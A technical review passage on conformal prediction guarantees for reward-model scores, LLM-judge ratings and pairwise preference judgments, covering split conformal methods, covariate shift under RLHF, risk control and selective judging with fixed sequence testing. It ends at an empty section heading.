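# Conformal prediction guarantees for reward and preference judgments under covariate shift

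## Reward models, human judgments and conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a predictive model's single output with an interval, or a set of possible labels, that contains the true label at a rate the user picks in advance, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered it in the 1990s. The method works with any model, however accurate. Its only real requirement is that the examples used to set the interval's width be exchangeable with the new examples it has to cover. This means that reordering all of them together must leave their joint distribution unchanged.

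A reward model is trained on human judgments to give a response a numerical score, and developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train chatbots and other language models. If the scores are off, training pushes the language model in the wrong direction, so error bars on the scores would be useful. But RLHF changes the language model's responses, so error bars based on the responses that human annotators labelled before training have to hold for the different ones it writes afterwards.

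### From human judgments to scores

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training process into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model to follow instructions. Next they collect human judgments of responses and train a reward model on them. Then they optimize the language model to get higher scores from the reward model. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became the standard for early chatbots, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

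A human judgment can be a rating or a comparison. A rating scores a single response, for instance from 1 (incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (correct, clear and notably helpful). In a comparison, the annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, often on a graded scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers usually discard the grades before training and keep only the winner, which is called a pairwise judgment. Comparisons are the common choice for training. The winner may only be the less wrong of two incorrect responses. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare responses, can replace the human in either task.

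To get from winners to scores, most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that predates language models by decades. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden strength r(x, y), and that the stronger response wins more often but not always:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal strengths give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%.

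The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per response. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, minimizing −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the collected pairs. A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. These models overfit quickly, and *RLBFF* (2025) reports training its Bradley-Terry model for only one pass over the data to avoid this.

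The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. Since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can even differ between prompts. A Bradley-Terry score of 4.1 therefore has no meaning by itself. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), which constructs conformal sets for rewards of this kind, removes the ambiguity by centring the rewards of all candidate responses to a prompt so that they sum to zero. It puts its uncertainty sets around these relative values.

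Conformal prediction measures a model's errors against observed labels, but nobody observes a Bradley-Terry reward, because annotators supply only the winner of each comparison. With comparisons alone, any statement about the underlying reward therefore depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption. An interval meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time needs actual ratings in the calibration data and a model that predicts on the rating scale.

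### From scores to a new policy

Researchers call the language model under training the policy, and write it π(y | x), a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy, π_ref, is the same model before optimization. Training raises the average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference:

maximize E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses sampled from the new policy. It measures, in nats, how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows quickly when the new policy gives high probability to responses that were rare under the reference. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. When training policies, *RLBFF* searched over β values of 0.01 and 0.05 and selected 0.01, the weaker penalty.

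The penalty is there because the score is only a proxy for what people want, and hard optimization of a proxy eventually makes the real thing worse. It also gives the problem an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. The optimal policy is therefore the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. Suppose the reference splits its probability evenly between two responses with rewards 1 and 0. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives the first response 88% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.33 nats. At β = 0.1, the odds in favor of the first response are e¹⁰ to 1, or roughly 22,000 to 1. Actual training runs only approximate this optimum, but they also shift probability toward responses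 with higher rewards.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect without training. The system draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward score. (This n is unrelated to the number of calibration examples, also called n below.) This changes the distribution of responses that users see without changing the language model's weights. With 16 independent draws, the kept response falls in the top tenth of the reference policy's score distribution about 81% of the time, against 10% for a single draw. Lambert notes that KL distance can also be measured for best-of-n, and that reinforcement learning typically moves much further.

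### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction has a full and a split version. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) presents the full version as the general one, but it requires refitting the model for every candidate label of every new example, which is infeasible for a language model. The split version needs only one fit and some labelled data not used in that fit. From here on, X is a prompt and a response, Y is the human label, f(X) is the reward model's prediction of that label, and α is the miss rate the user will tolerate.

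1. Train the reward model, then freeze it.
2. Take n human-labelled examples that played no part in the training. This is the calibration set. For each one, compute a nonconformity score, a number for how badly the label fits the prediction. The simplest choice is the absolute error, Sᵢ = |Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)|.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. Compute k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up to a whole number, and let q be the k-th smallest score. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.
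4. For a new prompt and response, return every label whose nonconformity score is at most q. With absolute errors this is the interval f(X) ± q.

The calibration examples must be separate from the training data. Overfitting makes the model's errors on its training examples too small, so a threshold set from those errors would be too tight.

A calibration set might have nine absolute errors: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.8, and then 3.0. With α = 0.2, the rule gives k = 0.8 × 10 = 8. The eighth smallest error is 0.8, so the interval is ±0.8 around any new score. If the reward model predicts 3.6 for a new response, the interval runs from 2.8 to 4.4. With α = 0.1, k is 9, and the interval widens to ±3.0 because the ninth smallest error is the outlier. With α = 0.05, k is 10, but there are only nine errors, so the interval is infinite. A finite interval needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples,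 which is 19 for 95% coverage and 99 for 99%.

The proof is a counting argument about ranks. Because the reward model is frozen, the n calibration scores and the new example's score all come from the same fixed function. The examples are exchangeable, so the n + 1 scores are too. If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.

Now compare the new score with q. If its rank among all n + 1 is k or lower, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so the k-th smallest calibration score lies above it and the interval covers the label. If its rank is higher than k, at least k calibration scores lie below it, so q does too and the interval misses. Coverage therefore happens exactly when the rank is at most k, which has probability k/(n + 1). Rounding up moved k by less than one, so

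1 − α ≤ P(Y is in the interval) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

In the nine-error example, the probability is exactly 8/10. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, credit the lower bound to Vovk and his co-authors and the upper bound to later work by Lei and colleagues. Ties between scores can only raise coverage, so the lower bound still holds when they occur. The upper bound requires either no ties or a random rule for breaking them. This matters when whole-number scores from an LLM judge are compared with whole-number human ratings, which can produce many ties.

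The 80% is an average over everything random in the procedure, including the draw of the calibration set. For a particular set of nine errors, the true coverage of the resulting interval, here ±0.8, may be far from 80%. If the examples are independent and there are no ties, about one in five calibration sets of nine examples gives a true coverage below 70%. With 999 examples, the true coverage has a standard deviation of only about 1.3 percentage points.

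### What "distribution-free" means

Statisticians call this guarantee distribution-free because the bound holds for any joint distribution of inputs and labels. It does not require errors to follow a bell curve or ratings to vary smoothly with the response. The bound also holds for any model and at every sample size, not only in the limit of infinite data.

Conformal intervals can be valid without being useful. A broken reward model that predicts 3 for every response on a 1-to-5 scale still gets valid intervals, but they may well run from 1 to 5. The guarantee holds for any data distribution as long as calibration and test examples are exchangeable, so it does not allow the distribution to change between calibration and use. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, warn against reading it as if it did, and they call exchangeability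 a strong assumption in its own way. Independent draws from one common distribution satisfy it. So does sampling without replacement from a fixed pool, as when a team labels a batch of responses and randomly sets some aside.

The rank argument guarantees marginal coverage, which is the probability that the interval contains the true label, averaged over all inputs. Conditional coverage is stronger and requires the same rate at each individual input. Suppose that 90% of the prompts are casual chat and 10% are mathematics, and that the intervals cover 95% of the human ratings on chat and 45% on mathematics. Marginal coverage is then 90%, but the intervals miss more than half of the ratings on mathematics. Conditional coverage for every input cannot be guaranteed without extra assumptions about the data or the model.

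Marginal coverage counts misses and ignores their size. In the nine-error example, the large error could be 3.0 or 300 and the interval would stay at ±0.8. Risk control is an extension of conformal prediction for cases where that is not good enough. The user picks a loss that shrinks as the interval widens and cannot exceed some maximum B, and the method keeps the expected loss on a new example below a chosen level. The standard recipe is to take the narrowest interval for which

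(sum of the n calibration losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen level

The extra B stands for the new example's loss, which is assumed to be as large as possible. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the recipe gives the ordinary interval, which is ±0.8 in the example. Suppose instead that the loss is the distance by which a label falls outside the interval, capped at 3 points, and that the user wants an average loss of at most 0.5. The calibration losses may then add up to no more than 2, and the narrowest interval that achieves this is ±1.0, because the outlier at 3.0 then misses by 2. If the outlier had been 2.0, an interval of about ±0.53 would have been enough, so with this loss the size of the worst error affects the width. Risk control still relies on exchangeability, so it changes what the user can bound but does not solve the problem of a moving policy.

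### When calibration and test responses differ

The joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y can be split into the distribution of X and the distribution of Y given X, and exchangeability can fail through a change in either one.

Covariate shift changes only the first part. The mix of prompts and responses changes, but a human would label any given prompt and response just as before. In the chat-and-mathematics example, coverage drops from 90% to 70% if half the prompts are now mathematics and nothing else has changed. The shift exposes a failure of conditional coverage that already existed.

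Tibshirani and colleagues measured the effect on a data set of 1,503 noise measurements from NASA aerofoils. They fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated 90% intervals on another quarter, and tested on the rest. Over 5,000 random splits, average coverage was 90.2%. They then resampled the test points with probabilities proportional to an exponential function of two of the five input variables, and the same intervals covered only 82.2%. (Weighting the calibration errors by the known shift repaired this.)

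The shift in the aerofoil example has the same form as the shift in RLHF, where the KL-penalized objective exponentially reweights the reference policy. In RLHF, however, the reweighting favours responses with high reward scores, and the reward score is the prediction that the interval surrounds. If the reward model overrates some kinds of response, the policy shifts towards them.

Label shift given the response is a change in the second part, meaning that humans label the same prompt and response differently. Many authors call this concept shift, and use "label shift" for a change in how frequent each label is. It can happen because a company hires new annotators or rewrites its guidelines. It can also happen with the same annotators because, as Lambert points out, preferences drift, even within one long labelling session. Suppose a new guideline lowers every rating by one point. If a score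 used to match the rating exactly, an interval of ±0.8 around it now always misses, even though the responses are the same. Detecting this change requires new human labels, however much is known about the policy.

RLHF produces covariate shift by design, because the calibration responses come from the reference policy while the responses being scored come from a policy that training has changed. Some recent work gives this shift little attention. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) computes conformal intervals for fresh responses during training, but its coverage theorem assumes that those responses are exchangeable with the calibration samples. This assumption is reasonable if the policy has not changed since calibration, but it becomes harder to defend with each update.

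*C-GRPO* (2026) proves the two-sided bound above for any fixed policy, but renewing the bound after a policy update is easier in its setting than with human ratings. Its calibration examples are prompts paired with target answers, so one can run the updated policy on the same prompts and recompute all the nonconformity scores without new annotation. A human rating belongs to one particular response. When the updated policy writes a different response, the old rating does not directly measure it, so a fresh calibration set requires more human labour, and the new guarantee lasts only until the next update.

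Prinster and colleagues prove that coverage can be guaranteed without exchangeability for any joint distribution that has a density. Suppose someone sees all n + 1 examples in a bag, without knowing which of them is the test example. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the test example, and the rank argument needs nothing more. Without exchangeability, some are likelier than others, but coverage is still provable if one can compute these probabilities. In full generality, this requires knowing the density and going through every possible ordering of the data, which means more than 3.6 million orderings for nine calibration examples and one test example. Exchangeability is therefore only a convenience in theory, but in practice anyone who drops it needs to know how the test example came about.

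Once the policy has changed, several approaches could stand in for exchangeability. Developers can compute the probability the policy gives to any response, before and after training. They can also keep collecting human labels and correct the intervals as misses occur, though Prinster and colleagues observe that such guarantees are most meaningful in the long run and less so for the response at hand. A third option is to restrict how far the policy moves. Each approach rests on a different assumption about responses, annotators or both, and researchers disagree about which of these assumptions hold in RLHF.

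## Intervals for reward scores and ratings from held-out human labels

The most direct way to put error bars on a reward score is to collect human labels for the kind of response being scored, keep them out of training, and calibrate on them once. The guarantee holds for any judge and any sample size, without retraining. Calibrating with absolute errors requires only the judge's scores, so the method also works for a judge behind a commercial API. A team that switches judges can rescore the same responses and recalibrate without paying for new labels.

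The usual alternatives have no such guarantee. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that language models tend to overstate their confidence when asked for it, and that estimating uncertainty from many generations takes a lot of compute.

### What the interval covers

Since nobody observes a Bradley-Terry reward, the calibration labels have to be human ratings or some other observable quantity. (With comparisons alone, one can still bound how often a judge agrees with annotators, perhaps by letting it abstain on hard pairs.)

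Covering a rating is different from covering the latent Bradley-Terry reward. If annotators prefer response A to response B in 88% of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model puts A's reward about two points above B's. If the same annotators rate the responses separately, they might give A a 4 and B a 3, or they might give both a 5 because the scale goes no higher. Converting an interval for the rating into one for the reward would require a known relation between the two scales, which distribution-free methods do not assume.

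A rating also varies with the annotator. If half of all annotators would rate a response 2 and the other half would rate it 4, an interval that covers 90% of its ratings has to contain both values, however well the reward model predicts the average. More training data would reduce uncertainty about the latent reward but would not narrow this interval.

Rating intervals give some information about typical opinion. An interval that contains more than half of the ratings a response would get must contain their median. If the overall miss rate is 10%, at most 20% of responses can have a miss rate of 50% or more, so the interval contains the median rating at least 80% of the time.

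Benchmarks often average several ratings per response, which changes the target again. Suppose single ratings are normally distributed around a response's mean with a standard deviation of one point, and the model predicts that mean perfectly. An interval of ±0.95 then covers 90% of three-rating averages but only 66% of single ratings.

### Coverage on random splits

Sheng and colleagues tested nine conformal methods on three LLM judges: GPT-4o mini and the open models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The judges rated 1,600 article summaries from the SummEval benchmark and 1,400 dialogue summaries from the DialSumm benchmark on consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance. They also rated step-by-step reasoning from ROSCOE, a collection of four data sets with about 200 examples each. The target was the average of three human ratings for each summary and a rating of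 overall quality for each piece of reasoning. For each of 30 random seeds, Sheng and colleagues calibrated on half of a data set and tested on the other half, aiming for 90% coverage.

A judge produces both a rating and a probability for each possible rating. Most of the nine methods feed the five log-probabilities into a small second model that predicts the human label. In conformalized quantile regression (CQR), this model predicts a lower and an upper limit for the label. The nonconformity score is the label's distance from the nearer limit, and it is negative if the label lies between the limits. If the limits are 2.5 and 4.0, a label of 4.3 scores 0.3 and a label of 3.0 scores −0.5. The calibration threshold then moves both limits outwards, or inwards if it is negative. A threshold of 0.2 would give an interval from 2.3 to 4.2. Unlike a fixed ±q, this interval can be wider for some responses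 than for others. Two other methods, R2CCP and CHR, divide the scale into bins, estimate how likely the label is to fall into each, and keep the likely ones.

The table gives average widths and coverage for GPT-4o mini. The scale runs from 1 to 5, so the widest possible interval is 4 points.

| Data | CQR | R2CCP | CHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, consistency | 1.15 / 94.2% | 0.69 / 90.9% | 0.67 / 89.0% |
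| SummEval, coherence | 2.87 / 93.2% | 2.62 / 89.6% | 2.41 / 83.0% |
| SummEval, fluency | 1.44 / 92.9% | 0.92 / 89.4% | 0.94 / 88.9% |
| SummEval, relevance | 2.09 / 90.9% | 1.97 / 89.7% | 1.74 / 82.6% |
| ROSCOE, DROP | 3.82 / 96.7% | 2.43 / 84.7% | 1.86 / 68.9% |
| ROSCOE, e-SNLI | 3.04 / 96.6% | 1.75 / 84.0% | 1.36 / 72.2% |

A random split makes the two halves exchangeable. Coverage near 90% therefore confirms that the software achieves the coverage the theorem guarantees. It cannot show whether the intervals would have similar coverage for responses from a different model.

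For the same reason, low coverage on a random split needs an explanation. A small calibration set should make coverage vary more from split to split but should not lower its average. This counts against Sheng and colleagues' suggestion that the reasoning sets are too small for good calibration. With about 100 examples in each half, the average over 30 splits should be within about two points of 90%, but CHR's coverage on DROP is 68.9%.

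More likely, some implementations depart from the recipe, for instance by fitting the second model and setting the threshold on the same examples. In the study, R2CCP's average coverage rose towards 90% as the calibration set grew, as it would if overfitting were the cause. Another method, LVD, gives more weight to calibration errors from responses similar to the test response, but the paper's formula for the threshold omits the test example's own weight. The worst result came from a method for ordered categories, which covered only 13.7% of GPT-4o mini's fluency labels.

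Intervals built from ordinary absolute errors have done better. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested them on 240 SummEval summaries, written by eight systems for 30 articles. Four judges rated each summary from 1 to 5, and the intervals were meant to contain the average human rating, rounded to a whole number. Over 20 random half-and-half splits, average coverage reached the required level for all 16 combinations of judge and criterion, at permitted miss rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%.

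Both studies appear to split their data by summary rather than by article, so summaries of the same article can fall on both sides of the split. If so, the measured coverage applies to new summaries of articles already seen. A guarantee for new articles would require holding out whole articles, and 30 articles provide much less information than 240 independent examples.

Combining several judges might make the intervals less dependent on any one of them. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) uses 40% of the data to calibrate an interval for each judge and takes a weighted average of the endpoints. It uses another 10% to recalibrate the averaged interval and the remaining half for testing. If the weights are fixed in advance, recalibration restores the guarantee no matter how poor the judges are. With a data set of 200, however, recalibration would use only 20 examples, and the true coverage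 would have a standard deviation of about six percentage points.

Liu's reported results are hard to reconcile with this method. Coverage for CHR on CosmosQA, another ROSCOE data set, is 74.0%, although the split is random and the paper's theorem guarantees 90%. Recalibration should have brought coverage to about 90%. Instead, the multi-judge figures are close to plain averages of the single-judge ones, which are 73.1%, 76.5% and 72.7% for CHR on CosmosQA. The single-judge figures are also identical to those of Sheng and colleagues, even though the split is different. Until someone reruns the experiment, it is not good evidence that several judges give better intervals than one.

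### Ratings in whole steps

Human ratings take discrete values, but most of these methods return continuous intervals. On a whole-number scale, an interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only one possible rating, 3. Sheng and colleagues fit such intervals to the scale, a step they call boundary adjustment. Shrinking this interval to just 3 removes no possible ratings, and expanding it to run from 2 to 4 adds two, so neither change can lower coverage.

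In the experiments, the adjustment often raised coverage while barely widening the intervals on average. For the Qwen judge on e-SNLI, LVD's coverage rose from 86.0% to 95.5% while the average width stayed at 1.91, presumably because the adjustment shortened some intervals and lengthened others. The gains were mostly larger on the reasoning data, where ratings move in whole points, than on the summaries, where ratings are averages of three and move in steps of a third. But boundary adjustment preserves a guarantee only if the original interval had one. It raised CHR's coverage on DROP from 68.9% to 78.9%, still well below 90%.

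### What the width is worth

Gupta and Kumar's sets are valid, but most are too large to be useful. At 90% coverage, they contained on average about 3.0 of the five possible ratings for relevance, 3.9 for coherence, and 4.9 for both fluency and consistency. A set of all five ratings always contains the human rating, so it gives no information about the summary. A set of four typically rules out only one end of the scale, leaving ratings from 2 to 5, for example.

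Permitting a higher miss rate may not make the sets smaller. For one judge, Mistral-Small-3.1, the fluency sets averaged 4.99 values out of five at a permitted miss rate of 20%, and they covered every label. Because the judge's score and the target are both whole numbers, the threshold can only be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Around a score of 3, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 expands the set from three values to all five.

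Gupta and Kumar propose accepting a judge's score when the prediction set has at most two values and considering human annotation when it has all five. This works only if set width predicts the judge's error on individual responses. Over 1,918 observations from all judges and criteria, they report a rank correlation of 0.576 between set width and the absolute difference between the judge's score and the human score. Within a single criterion, the correlation is much weaker: 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance.

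Most of the pooled correlation therefore seems to come from differences between criteria. Calibration computes the threshold from the judge's errors, so larger errors produce a larger threshold. This makes width a reasonable guide to which criteria to trust, but a poor guide to which responses to trust, because two responses that get the same score from the same judge also get the same set. Gupta and Kumar found that different judges tend to have wide sets for the same documents, with average correlations of 0.32 to 0.38 on three of the four criteria. They interpret this as evidence that width reflects how hard a document is to judge, but judges that give similar scores would produce the same pattern.

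Sheng and colleagues got much narrower intervals from the same benchmark. For GPT-4o mini on fluency, R2CCP's intervals averaged 0.92 points wide, while Gupta and Kumar's sets for that judge contained an average of 4.99 of the five values. The two studies used different prompts and slightly different targets, but the second model probably explains most of the gap. GPT-4o mini's raw fluency scores in Sheng and colleagues' study were off by almost two points on average. An interval around such a score has to be very wide, but a second model can learn the typical error and remove it.

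The narrow intervals do not prove that the judge is good at rating fluency. As Gupta and Kumar note, nearly all the summaries are fluent, so human ratings vary little. A model that ignored the summary and always predicted the usual rating would also get fairly narrow intervals. Comparing the judge's intervals with that baseline would show what the judge contributes.

The same correction makes the midpoint of an interval a more accurate score than the judge's raw rating. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, R2CCP midpoints cut the mean squared error on fluency from 3.91 to 0.44. The ranking of summaries changed much less. The midpoints' rank correlation with human scores was 0.330 on fluency and 0.512 on coherence, compared with 0.319 and 0.514 for a probability-weighted average of the judge's ratings. For the two open models, the correlation rose by about 0.06 on coherence. Midpoints are therefore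 useful for reporting absolute quality, but they would matter less for training a policy, because removing a constant error from every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

### Lower bounds for process reward models

Some targets can be estimated without human raters. A process reward model scores each step of reasoning instead of the finished response, and developers often read its score as the probability that the language model will reach the correct answer from that step. One can estimate this probability by having the language model continue from the step several times and calculating the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) did this in *Know What You Don't Know* for 500 questions from the training set of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, generating eight solutions per question and eight continuations from each step.

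They found that existing process reward models often overestimate the chance of success. This is costly if a system uses the score to decide how many attempts to make. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one correct answer with probability C takes

log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. For C = 99%, that means 7 attempts if p is 0.5 and 44 if p is 0.1. A system that believes p is 0.5 when it is really 0.1 stops after 7 attempts and has only a 52% chance of a correct answer. An underestimate merely wastes computing time.

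Park and colleagues therefore fine-tune a small part of the reward model to predict low quantiles of the success rate as well as its median. (Some methods for training policies also use reward models with quantile outputs.) With r for the prediction and p for the measured rate, the loss for the quantile β is

β · max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p)

At β = 0.1, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so the best prediction is one that the true rate exceeds about 90% of the time. A one-sided conformal step can guarantee this on new data, which training alone does not. The step computes the overestimate r − p, the predicted rate minus the true rate, on each held-out example, finds the threshold Q of these values by the usual rule, and subtracts Q from every new prediction. If the examples are exchangeable, the true rate is at least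 r − Q with probability at least 1 − α.

Park and colleagues use this step in a proof about best-of-n sampling. Their experiments use the fine-tuned model's predictions without the subtraction, so they do not test a conformal guarantee.

The test data did not come from a random split either. One test set, MATH500, contains other questions from the same benchmark, and the second contains harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. On solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the mean squared error of the reward model's prediction fell from 0.148 to 0.083 on MATH500 and from 0.414 to 0.069 on AIME. These figures are for the median prediction and do not measure how often the lower bound held. Lower predictions alone would also account for much of the gain on AIME, because the six language models in the study solved only 0.4% to 14%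 of the problems per attempt.

With the low quantile, the system did at least make more attempts on the harder problems. It used 23% to 64% of the 64 attempts allowed per question on MATH500, depending on the language model, and 91% to 100% on AIME.

The success rate also depends on which language model continues the reasoning. A stronger model may recover from a step where a weaker one usually fails, so a policy update can change the correct label even when the text stays the same. But relabelling for the updated policy needs no new annotation, as with the target answers in *C-GRPO*.

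## Guarantees for pairwise judgments

A rating interval can be narrow or wide, but a pairwise judgment has only two possible labels, A and B, so a conformal method can return only {A}, {B}, {A, B} or the empty set. Only {A} and {B} identify a preferred response, although {A, B} always contains the human label.

Suppose that human labels match the judge's best guess on 75% of pairs, and that all pairs are equally ambiguous. If a method returns the best guess alone on a share s of the pairs and {A, B} on the rest, its coverage is

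0.75s + (1 − s) = 1 − 0.25s

Suppose the judge correctly gives its best guess a probability of 75% on every pair. For 90% coverage, the method can then return a single label on at most 40% of pairs and must return {A, B} on at least 60%. Returning empty sets would raise that minimum. Ordinary split conformal prediction returns {A, B} on every pair if the nonconformity score is one minus the probability of the human label. About three quarters of the calibration scores are 0.25 and the rest are 0.75, so the 90% threshold is 0.75, which admits both labels. Reducing the share of {A, B} sets to 60% requires a rule that randomly cuts some of them to one label.

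If a judge returns {A, B} for 60% of pairs and a quarter of its verdicts on the other 40% are wrong, coverage is still 90%, because every {A, B} counts as a success. Marginal coverage does not bound the error rate among the verdicts, which anyone using them to rank models or label training data needs to know.

### Judging only when confident

The alternative is to let the judge abstain and to bound its disagreement with humans on the pairs it does judge. The judge gives each pair a confidence score and issues a verdict only if the score reaches a threshold λ. The aim is to choose λ so that

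P(verdict matches the human label | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose a judge agrees with humans on 75% of pairs. If all pairs are equally ambiguous, accepting only judgments above a confidence threshold does not help, because every threshold leaves a disagreement rate of 25%. But suppose half the pairs are clear and the judge matches humans on 95% of them, while the other half are ambiguous and it matches humans on 55%. If the confidence score separates the two groups, the judge can accept only the clear pairs and disagree with humans on 5% of them.

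Papers on this method call the share of accepted pairs "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of a conformal set. Abstaining on every pair satisfies the bound, so the share of pairs accepted matters as much as the error rate.

### Testing thresholds one at a time

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found in *Trust or Escalate* that judges' confidence scores overestimate their agreement with humans, whether the score is the probability of the chosen label or a number the judge gives when asked. They replace these scores with a method called simulated annotators, which prompts the judge five times, each time with five example judgments from a different human annotator, and averages each response's probability across the prompts. The response with the higher average is the judge's verdict, and that average is the confidence.

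For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat responses, this cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.217 to 0.095. The gap still fell to 0.113 when Jung and colleagues gave the example judgments random labels, so imitating real people accounts for only a small part of the gain.

The threshold comes from fixed sequence testing, a procedure from clinical trials:

1. List candidate thresholds from highest to lowest before looking at the human labels.
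2. At the highest threshold, count the accepted calibration pairs, n, and the disagreements with humans among them, k.
3. Pass the threshold if a judge with a true disagreement rate of α would produce k or fewer disagreements in n pairs with probability at most δ. This is an exact binomial calculation.
4. Move down the list until a threshold fails, and use the last one that passed. If the highest threshold fails, abstain on everything.

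With α and δ both at 10%, a threshold that accepts 100 calibration pairs passes with up to five disagreements. A threshold that accepts fewer than 22 pairs fails even with no disagreements, so the list of thresholds should start low enough to accept at least 22.

The guarantee follows from the order of the tests. The procedure can choose a threshold whose true disagreement rate is above α only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen threshold keeps disagreement on accepted pairs at or below α.

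This guarantee is stronger than the marginal guarantee of split conformal prediction, which averages over calibration sets, because at least 90% of calibration sets give a threshold that meets the target. It requires the calibration pairs to be independent draws from the same distribution as future pairs, which is slightly stronger than exchangeability. Like marginal coverage, the bound is an average over inputs, in this case the accepted pairs, so disagreement can still be frequent on one kind of prompt.

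Escalation extends the procedure to several judges. A cheap judge evaluates each pair first, and the pairs on which it abstains go to a stronger one. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo. They calibrate each judge on the pairs on which all earlier judges abstained, with δ/3 in place of δ. The overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it can exceed α only if at least one judge's rate does, which has probability at most 3 × δ/3 = δ.

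The experiments used 500 calibration pairs, δ = 10% and 1,000 random splits. On TL;DR, a data set of summaries of Reddit posts, the three judges together accepted 55.7% of pairs at a target of 90% agreement, and they reached the target in 90.8% of splits. GPT-4-turbo alone, with the lowest threshold that gave under 10% disagreement on the calibration set, reached the target in 47.5% of splits. On Chatbot Arena, which collects users' choices between two chatbots, the three judges accepted 63.2% of pairs at a target of 85% and reached the target in 91.0% of splits. GPT-4-turbo decided only 17.5% of the accepted pairs.

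Escalation saves less money than this suggests, because every judge needs five prompts per pair. On Chatbot Arena, it cost 2.8 times as much as querying GPT-4-turbo once per pair. With a single prompt per judge, it cost 0.66 times as much as GPT-4-turbo, and the share of pairs accepted fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

### A weaker guarantee that accepts more pairs

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) replaces the binomial test with a simpler sum. Each accepted calibration pair adds 1 − α if the judge disagrees with the human label and subtracts α if it agrees. The method picks the most permissive threshold at which the sum is −1 or lower. With α = 10% and 100 accepted pairs, this allows nine disagreements, compared with five under the binomial test.

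In return, the guarantee is only that disagreement stays below α on average over calibration sets, so it can exceed α for an individual set. With Skywork-Critic, a model fine-tuned to compare responses, disagreement on the MT-Bench benchmark averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points across splits. Close to half of the splits therefore probably exceeded the 10% target.

Even the average guarantee does not hold in general. The proof assumes that the test pair could trade places with any calibration pair, but the threshold depends on the calibration labels and not on the test label. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of pairs and its confidence is unrelated to its errors. In about 11% of calibration sets, the ten most confident verdicts all happen to be right. The sum then reaches −1 and the method accepts some pairs. Whenever it accepts new pairs, it is wrong on 20% of them,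 twice the target. (Ordinary risk control avoids this problem by requiring a loss that can only move one way as the threshold changes. Here the sum can go up or down.)

The flaw does not show when confidence scores are informative and there are about 1,000 calibration pairs. Badshah and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs each from MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena. Over 1,000 random splits, average disagreement was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The share of pairs accepted ranged from 25% to 54% on MT-Bench, 43% to 58% on Chatbot Arena and 59% to 98% on RewardBench. On JudgeBench, a set of hard questions on reasoning, mathematics and code, the two smaller models accepted only 2% and 11% of pairs.

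They also report that the sequential test of Jung and colleagues accepts only 17% to 23% of MT-Bench pairs at the same target. However, they replaced the test's averaged probabilities with a vote among the five simulated annotators, which can only be 3–2, 4–1 or 5–0. With so few levels, the test could in effect accept only unanimous votes. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the low acceptance rate is due to the coarser confidence score and how much to the stricter guarantee.

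### Better confidence scores and more candidates

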